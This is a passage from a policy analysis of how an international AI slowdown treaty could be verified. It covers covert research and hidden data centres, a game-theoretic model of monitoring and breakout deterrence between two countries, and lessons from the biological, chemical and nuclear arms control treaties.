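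For this reason the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It permits work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. It bans some work that would make cheating easier, including new ways of training across many small sites.

Research leaves much less physical evidence than a large training run. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small, and the draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Algorithms are easy to copy and conceal. Experts may also disagree about whether an experiment advances general AI or only one application.

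Two things make secret research into AI training methods easier to detect. Probably only tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this research, so governments could keep in touch with many of them. Some of the most important ideas also show their value only in large experiments. A secret group that made a discovery on a small cluster would want to use it on a bigger one, where inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. AI could do most of the review and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. These inspections would not stop a group that also had a large secret data centre.

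Scher lists 28 measures and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects. A legal ban would also help, since most researchers would not want to risk their jobs or prison. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold improvement in algorithms would take at least ten years instead of one, and the limit of 16 chips would remain useful for much longer. The guess assumes that people still do most of the research. A group with a model capable of doing this work would need only chips, because it could run as many copies as its hardware allowed.

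### Who would escape most easily

Small groups would face the least oversight. Anyone with up to 16 H100s could experiment without supervision, and clusters of up to 100 might stay unregistered for two years. A lower limit would cover more of these groups but bring inspectors into ordinary offices and homes. Most of them are also the least dangerous, since they would need a major discovery to compete with a large laboratory.

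A secret state project would be more worrying, and Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. A government controls the police and customs officers who would normally look for illegal chips, and it can withhold some of its own chips from the first inventory. A site with 1,000 H100s draws only about 0.7 megawatts, too little to be identified reliably by satellite or from electricity records, yet it could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. A state could also run a secret project at military or intelligence sites that receive lighter inspections. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this might change as governments recognised AI's strategic importance.

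Countries outside the agreement would have no duty to report anything. The draft would deny them new chips and let them rent computing power only from monitored data centres, and it would allow members to use sanctions and ultimately force against a dangerous project. Trade restrictions would take time to work, because a non-member could keep the chips it already had and try to buy more from smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. A treaty with weak checks would restrain the best-known commercial developers long before it restrained a secret laboratory, because they run the largest sites and employ the most potential informants.

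## When monitoring makes it worthwhile for states to comply

No inspection system would catch every violation, so a government that joined an AI slowdown would still have to decide whether to cheat. It would weigh the gain from a breakout (a secret move to win a decisive lead) against the chance of getting caught. Before joining, it would also have to decide whether the agreement was worth the burden of inspections.

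*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines the two decisions in one model. Gan uses it to test agreements like Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

### Why both countries race without inspections

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each can pause its AI development or advance it, which gives four possible results for a country:

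- *C* (cooperation): both countries pause.
- *T* (breakout): it advances while the other pauses and does not respond.
- *R* (race): both advance.
- *S* (waiting): it pauses while the other advances.

Gan values survival at 1 for each country and strategic control at up to 4, which the countries split equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation, where both pause, is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A breakout, where one advances while the other pauses, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances. The table lists the leader's value first.

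| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The leader does better by advancing whether the follower pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). The follower faces the same choice, so both advance and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. This is a prisoners' dilemma.

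### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Monitoring gives a complying country a chance to respond to another country's breakout. Let *m* be the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress, and let *w* be the response window, the number of months the complying country has to detect and answer it. If discoveries come at random, the chance that inspectors find nothing in time is e^(−*mw*).

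A cheating country gets *T* if nobody discovers the breakout in time. If inspectors do discover it, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only *R*. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when:

e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* ≤ *C*

Solving for *m* gives the minimum level of monitoring:

*m* ≥ *ξ* / *w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)]

The symbol *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. With a response window of 12 months, deterring a breakout requires about 0.032 findings a month (0.383 / 12).

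Each country also pays for the monitoring, at a cost of *η* for each unit of *m*. It will join only if cooperation minus this cost is worth at least as much as racing, which sets a maximum:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*

Gan sets *η* at 27, so the maximum is 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible because the maximum is higher than the minimum. Both countries would choose the minimum, since it is cheaper.

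At 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, and would have only about a 32% chance of discovering it within the 12-month window. That is enough to deter a government that cares only about the average result. Cheating would give it a 68% chance of going undiscovered, with a payoff of 3.2, and a 32% chance of being discovered, with a payoff of 1.0. The average is 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying.

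If a government cheated anyway, however, it would have a 68% chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10%, the countries would need ln(10) / 12, or 0.19, findings a month, more than three times the maximum of 0.056 they would pay for. Even at that maximum, inspectors would discover only about half of all breakouts in time. A leader who valued control more than the other side had assumed might well try a breakout, and would probably succeed.

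Monitoring also cannot guarantee that the two countries will cooperate, because each is still better off racing if it expects the other to race.

### Why the agreement has a clock

A six-month lead gives the leader a 12-month response window because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader. In Gan's calibration, this "diffusion" initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, and its own research is slow.

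The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips even though neither improves its AI. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that breaks out later starts with more compute and catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Minimum findings per month | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
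| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring. The minimum meets the maximum at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. That is less than a third of the way through Plan A's five-year pause.

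In the example of a three-year pause, halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8. By then, too little time would remain for a breakout to succeed before the leader's scheduled restart. Doubling the cost would rule out cooperation from the start, because the countries would need a window of 13.8 months and have only 12.

How long cooperation lasts also depends on how fast the leader can restart its programme and how fast compute grows. If the leader took two months to restart after a discovery, cooperation would end at month 10.9. It would also end then if the leader could restart at once but compute doubled every three months instead of six.

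An agreement could make cooperation last longer by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this requirement reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a third. With the same reduction in the example, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, also raised the problem of growing compute in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He warned that if a deal collapsed, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had. In that case, he proposed destroying any data centres built after the deal. This would help only if a cheating government could not protect its new data centres. Governments could also prevent compute from growing by freezing the number of chips, but AI companies would then struggle to serve more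 customers.

### Testing the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control, and the results depend heavily on them. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the value of cooperation would rise to 3.4 and that of racing to 1.6, but the value of a breakout would rise to 4.8. The countries would then need a response window of about 8.6 months, and the agreement would end around month 12.

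The real situation may not be a prisoners' dilemma, because each country may prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that both countries would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, because trying could start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls or upset a country's own political system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give an example in *Against racing to AGI* in which mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country and racing alone is worth only 3. With such values, *ξ* is negative and neither country needs monitoring as a deterrent, though each may still want it as reassurance.

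In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whether two rival governments pause or race depends on how harmful they think a loss of control would be. Both pause if they think it would be very harmful, and both race if they fear it less than a rival's victory, particularly when neither is far ahead. Between these cases, the leader may pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake.

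Opinions differ on how much China wants to win such a race. Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that Americans largely constructed the story of a race to superintelligence. But the paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely accepted. China would then be more tempted to attempt a breakout, and deterrence would require more monitoring.

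The model also requires a credible threat to restart development. In the example, a leader that discovers a breakout does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). But Gan finds that the threat may not be credible if a race is too dangerous. In Gan's simulation of a race between two countries, which starts from the AI Futures Project's 75% risk for full-speed development, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause would make a race less dangerous, so the threat would become credible after 6.1 months. The cost of monitoring would then end cooperation at month 10.4.

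If the risk from unrestrained development were much lower, at 25%, the leader would be willing to restart, but both countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would end almost immediately.

Gan's definition of a successful breakout is also questionable, because the follower only has to pass the leader's frozen level of AI, even though the leader could still win the longer race. In one simulation, the follower passes the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts, in month 39.6. The 18.9-month limit therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for launching a military or cyber attack.

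Gan also assumes that inspectors never accuse a country that is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that false alarms make agreements harder to sustain, since a country might be punished even if it complied. Suppose each of two countries faced an average of one false alarm every 100 months. The chance of at least one false alarm during a three-year pause would be 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51%. Governments could investigate an alarm before restarting, but the investigation would use up part of the response window.

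Finally, the model has only two countries. A third country with an advanced AI programme would have its own temptation to break the pause and its own response window, and monitoring would have to deter whichever of the three was hardest to deter. If the third country refused to join, its progress would increase what the other two lose by pausing.

### When inspections endanger security

Gan's measure of the cost of monitoring includes only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this cost is usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. Kokotajlo's estimates suggest that it would be small for AI too. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

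In Gan's example, by contrast, the minimum monitoring costs each country 27 × 0.032, or about 0.86, slightly more than its whole AI programme. If Kokotajlo's figures are right and the hardware detects breakouts as often as the model requires, monitoring costs would not end the agreement during a three-year pause.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the greater obstacle is what inspectors might learn. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the countries cannot make a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, countries can always make a deal if monitoring doesn't endanger their security, however tempting it is to cheat.

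Iraq in the 1990s shows how serious this danger can be. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow his regime. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so Saddam had good reason to fear visits to the presidential palaces. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

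Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count during construction, but not armies or air forces. Verifying limits on those forces would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

American and Soviet negotiators later found a way to reduce the risk. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators devised narrower inspections for the final treaty, signed in 1987. One method used a sensor at a missile factory to recognise banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Devices that intercept traffic between AI chips could play a similar role in data centres.

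Many large AI data centres belong to private companies, so inspecting them would expose fewer military secrets than inspecting an army base. But inspectors might steal the leader's algorithms or find weaknesses that a hacker could use. Leaked algorithms would help the follower catch up and shorten the response window. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and faster diffusion would shorten it.

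Security concerns could therefore limit monitoring more than its cost does. If governments refused inspections intrusive enough to produce more than 0.04 findings a month, they would need a response window of about 9.6 months (0.383 / 0.04). The agreement would end between months 8 and 9, however cheap the inspections were.

### Why identical inspections do not deter equally

Monitoring that deters one country may be too weak to deter another. After 12 months of the pause in Gan's main example, inspectors must average 0.032 findings a month to deter the leader and 0.045 to deter the follower. If they averaged the same 0.038 in both countries, the leader would comply but the follower would do better by cheating.

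The leader can also be the harder country to deter. Gan's main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out. If growing compute shortens that window as well, then after a year it could be down to about seven months, and deterring the leader would take about 0.055 findings a month. Negotiators would have to decide which country needed closer monitoring without knowing which assumption was right.

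Unequal stakes have a similar effect. If the leader expects to win 55% of strategic control in an open race and the follower expects 45%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating. Even if both countries had a 12-month window, deterring the leader would take 0.024 findings a month and deterring the follower 0.040, about two-thirds more.

A follower with more compute is even harder to deter, because it depends less on copying the leader. If it had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind in capability, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for unless monitoring became cheaper.

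China may be closer to the United States than the follower is to the leader in Gan's main example, where the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Parrack put American compute at about nine times China's, which gives China about 11% as much as the United States. If both countries used their chips equally well, and other conditions matched Gan's, the agreement would end between months 2.5 and 8. Chan puts China's best models "several months or more" behind, while Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis that found the American lead narrowing.

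Plan A would deliberately make the countries more alike by having AI developers publish their research. Publication would also help safety researchers and prevent one company or country from gaining too much power. But if a follower caught up this way, the leader would have less time to respond to a breakout. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Washington would probably reject such concessions, while Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

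Coe and Vaynman expect the same inspection to threaten a closed state more than an open one, because an open state's press already reports much of what inspectors would see. China might therefore have more to lose from an inspection than the United States, even though outsiders would have more need to inspect China. Negotiators could agree to inspect both countries equally often, at the rate needed to deter whichever was harder to deter. The other country would then have to accept more inspections than were needed to deter it.

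The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have not announced any inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). IFP had recommended in August that Washington use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. If the talks reach verification, negotiators will have to decide whether equal treatment means the same number of inspections or the same strength of deterrence.

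## Whether governments have kept arms control agreements

The deterrence model estimates how much monitoring would keep a government from cheating on an AI pause. Governments have signed agreements to limit weapons, and some governments cheated. The four agreements below differ most in who could check compliance.

| Agreement | What it limited | Who could check | Known or alleged violation | How others found out | What followed |
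|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | Nobody | Large Soviet weapons programme | An accident and defectors | Russian admission, no penalty |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors until 2001 | New Russian cruise missile | American intelligence | US withdrawal in 2019 |
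| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | International inspectors | Syrian attacks and hidden stocks | Investigations after attacks | Air strikes, loss of voting rights |
| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | American and Russian inspectors until 2020 | Russian refusal of inspections | Russia refused openly | Expiry in 2026 |

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

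The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and began a major expansion of its weapons programme soon afterwards. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that more than 60,000 people had worked on the whole programme in the late 1980s. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

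In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible. Foreign governments had strong suspicions but could not investigate on site for more than a decade. After Russia let them visit the city, Meselson and colleagues settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), which showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

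Defectors gave Britain and the United States better evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, another Biopreparat official, moved to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories, and nobody punished it.

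Alibek said that Soviet officials had assumed the United States was lying when it announced in 1969 that it would give up its biological weapons. The United States did destroy its stocks, but it could not prove this without inspections. The lack of inspections therefore hid the Soviet programme from the Americans and helped Soviet officials justify it to themselves.

Negotiators spent six years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching violators. That September, the New York Times reported that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials wanted to learn what an enemy could do and considered the projects legal because the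 convention permits protective work. Some arms control lawyers doubted that it permits anyone to build a bomb. An AI treaty that exempted defensive research would invite the same dispute.

### The missiles that inspectors could count

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. By June 1991 their countries had destroyed every missile they had declared under it, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each country kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left the gates.

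Inspections under the INF Treaty and two later treaties on long-range weapons did not require advanced technology. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes them as mainly counting and measuring length. Each treaty set a yearly quota of between 10 and 28 visits. Inspectors went only to declared sites, while satellites and spies were used to search for secret ones.

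INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the alleged violation came later. According to American officials, Russia tested a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in two steps. It first launched the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

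The United States made the accusation public in 2014, and American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile by 2017. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under 500 km. It also accused the United States of installing missile defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. It also had reason to leave because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built large numbers of such missiles.

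Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because intelligence agencies noticed the missile. The response was much slower, with the two governments arguing for five years after the public accusation. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the other country has at most 12 months to detect a breakout and respond.

### Chemical stockpiles and chemical attacks

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of them. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline. Russia also finished late, in 2017.

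A state can destroy every weapon it declared and may still have others it did not declare. Six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed them by the following June. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then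 vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

Syrian forces also dropped chlorine. States may own chlorine to purify drinking water and violate the convention only when they use it as a weapon, so no inventory could have ruled out such attacks. AI chips pose a similar difficulty because they also have both permitted and forbidden uses.

The penalties came slowly and did little. The United States launched missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, at other sites in 2018. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors got real cooperation only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. They then learned of about 100 sites that might have had a role in the programme, beyond the 26 his government had declared.

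### The exception that Congress wrote

The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection of a suspected site. The United States was an early champion of the idea. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have opened suspicious government sites to inspectors almost without exception. The milder final text lets the host cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, but the host may not turn them away.

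Congress nevertheless allowed the president, in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the president alone decides that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

A refusal under the act would be legal in the United States but would still break the treaty. No president is known to have refused an inspection on these grounds, but the clause still does harm because any other government that wanted to keep inspectors out could point to it, and American diplomats would have trouble answering.

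Congress could do the same to an AI treaty. American negotiators might promise to admit Chinese inspectors to any suspected data centre, and Congress could then pass an implementing law that let the president exempt any of them. The chemical weapons act would give the Chinese government reason to expect this.

### Nuclear limits after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. They exchanged data on the location of their missiles and bombers, and each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to keep to the limits.

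American officials could then no longer be sure that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, which inspectors used to count.

New START expired in February 2026. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and rejected President Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits in the meantime. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new era of arms control that includes China. Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом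 хорошего*, 2026).

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their declaration gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The three countries have taken part in a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, but it has produced no limits.

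China has refused three-way nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of the other two. An AI agreement would face a related problem, because China also has far less AI compute than the United States. An equal cap on compute would constrain the United States first, while a freeze at existing levels would preserve the US lead, and China has already rejected an unequal position in nuclear weapons.

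### What decades of nuclear inspection suggest for AI

Baker examined three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each category has had no known major failure, though weaker systems have failed.

The worst failures involved secret sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its original agreements covered only the facilities that a state declared. No state is known to have tried to take a significant quantity of material from a site inspected under these agreements, but Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built facilities they did not declare, and the inspectors missed them.

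Iraq came close to a bomb in this way, which led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol in the 1990s. The protocol lets the agency investigate suspicious locations elsewhere in a country, most of which it learns about from national intelligence services. The protocol has a good record but has had little testing, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it and many states have not accepted it. Evaluations take time even without a crisis, and in 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under the protocol had undeclared nuclear activities.

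Baker is cautiously hopeful about AI agreements. Governments have accepted inspectors at nuclear power plants and even at nuclear missile bases, so they could conceivably accept foreign inspectors at data centres. The IAEA's verification budget was only about $150 million in 2022. But the comparison with nuclear inspections holds only if engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing what companies compute on them, and if governments first build a limited system that they can expand.

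The IAEA's inspection schedule would transfer badly to AI. The agency sets the interval between inspections by how quickly a state could turn a material into a weapon, and it typically visits every one, three or twelve months. A cluster of AI chips can be used to break a rule much faster. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban, takes one H100 chip about 11,700 days. Monthly visits would therefore suit clusters of up to 11,700 / 30, or 390, chips. A larger cluster could finish a banned run between two visits, so inspectors would need instruments that stay on site.

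Nuclear inspectors also look for a quantity that barely changes, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, though critics think the true figure is lower. Thieves can also copy AI models, which they can't do with plutonium.

An AI agreement may also have less time to develop than nuclear inspections did. Those began with a narrow set of facilities around 1960 and took almost four decades to reach the Additional Protocol, after a near-disaster in Iraq. Many AI forecasters expect systems that can replace human researchers within a year or two. Baker's advice to start with a weak inspection system and strengthen it later is sound, but an AI agreement might have to work before anyone could learn from its first failure.

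### What a good record of compliance shows

States appear to keep most of their treaties most of the time, and political scientists disagree about how encouraging that is.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argue that states generally intend to obey the agreements they sign, because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests, their officials follow established rules by habit, and open violation is embarrassing. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are an ambiguous text, a lack of money or administrative control, or a deadline that came too soon. Punishment does little to fix these problems, so Chayes and Chayes recommend openness, forums to settle disputes, and practical help.

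In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that governments choose which treaties to sign, and often choose ones that require little of them. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how much it changes what a state would have done anyway. States comply almost perfectly with a shallow treaty even without enforcement. Under a deep one, each side gains more by cheating while the other complies, so a larger threat of punishment is needed to deter it.

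An R&D compute cap can illustrate depth, or how much an agreement changes what countries do. Suppose a treaty let each country use 15% of its AI compute for frontier research. A country that had planned to use 12% could comply without slowing down at all. But a country that had planned to use 64%, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, would have to give up more than three-quarters of its research compute.

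Much of the nuclear record looks shallow by this measure. When New START took effect in 2011, Russia reported 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the limit of 1,550. The United States had 1,800 and had to cut about 14%. An earlier treaty, from 2002, had no verification of its own, and its limits officially applied for a single day. Baker notes that American intelligence could not confidently verify Russian compliance but expected it anyway, because Russia could hardly afford to maintain a larger arsenal.

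The INF Treaty was much deeper, since it eliminated whole classes of working missiles, and both sides kept it for about two decades. This also fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument, because inspectors could detect most violations and either side could have responded to one by deploying missiles again. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits it even better, because the ban on biological weapons was deep for a government that wanted them, and there was neither inspection nor punishment.

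Chayes and Chayes better explain why Russia and the United States were late in destroying their chemical weapons. Russia lacked money and received foreign help to build its disposal plants. In the United States, communities near the depots opposed incinerators, and Congress made the army develop alternatives. Neither government was trying to keep a usable arsenal, and a penalty would not have sped up construction of the plants. But ambiguity and incapacity cannot explain Biopreparat or Khan Shaykhun, where officials knew exactly what the rules forbade.

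An AI slowdown could fail because officials honestly disagree about whether an experiment counts as capabilities research, or because a government can't find all the chips on its own territory. A joint commission and technical assistance would help with these problems. But a pause at the frontier would be one of the deepest agreements either country had ever signed, because both regard AI as a source of wealth and military power. High compliance with shallower treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would keep it.

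### China's record and the comparison with trade

Opponents of an AI treaty often cite China's conduct in trade. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to escape their burdens. They expect China to sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, while American courts hold American companies to the terms. They argue that the United States should deny China chips and other inputs and develop AI as fast as it can.

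Their article is advocacy, and its evidence on trade is thin. Better evidence comes from China's promise in January 2020 to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown found that China bought only 57% of the total it had promised, and none of the additional $200 billion. The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. Verification was easy because customs offices publish the figures, yet China faced no serious penalty.

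China's record at the World Trade Organization (WTO) is more mixed. Bacchus, Lester and Zhu (2018), in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO*, examined 22 completed complaints against China. China took some step towards opening its market in all but one, which the complaining country had not pursued. But American trade officials say China often obeys a ruling narrowly and keeps the underlying policy through subsidies or informal pressure. A government could similarly obey a limit on AI training runs and move its effort into work the agreement doesn't cover.

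A promise about software may be a closer parallel. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye reported a steep drop in Chinese intrusions the next year, but the decline had begun in 2014. By late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency was accusing China of breaking the agreement. Observers could not easily tell whether the agreement had changed China's behaviour or merely described a change already under way, which is the difficulty Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified.

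China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, argues that rules on AI would be easier to enforce than rules on trade. American tariffs on China failed partly because tens of thousands of exporters could send goods through other countries. Only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the AI frontier, and their governments can summon the chief executives by name. Andrade also argues that a company cannot avoid a shared technical standard for testing models by going through another country.

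Having few developers makes a rule easier to enforce if the government wants to enforce it, but close ties between the state and the laboratories also make it easier for a government to conceal cheating. Chips have already spread through the kind of smuggling network that Andrade hopes to prevent, and a developer can make a model underperform on a test. The essay warns that the opportunity it describes is shrinking as companies release open-weight models and sell access abroad.

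Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time, model weights and talent cannot be inspected or capped. Yet their policy requires the United States to track chips worldwide and police who rents them. If the United States can do that without China's cooperation, inspectors China lets in should be able to do at least some of it. Their stronger point is that export controls don't depend on China's good faith, while a treaty partly would.

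### American reliability and domestic politics

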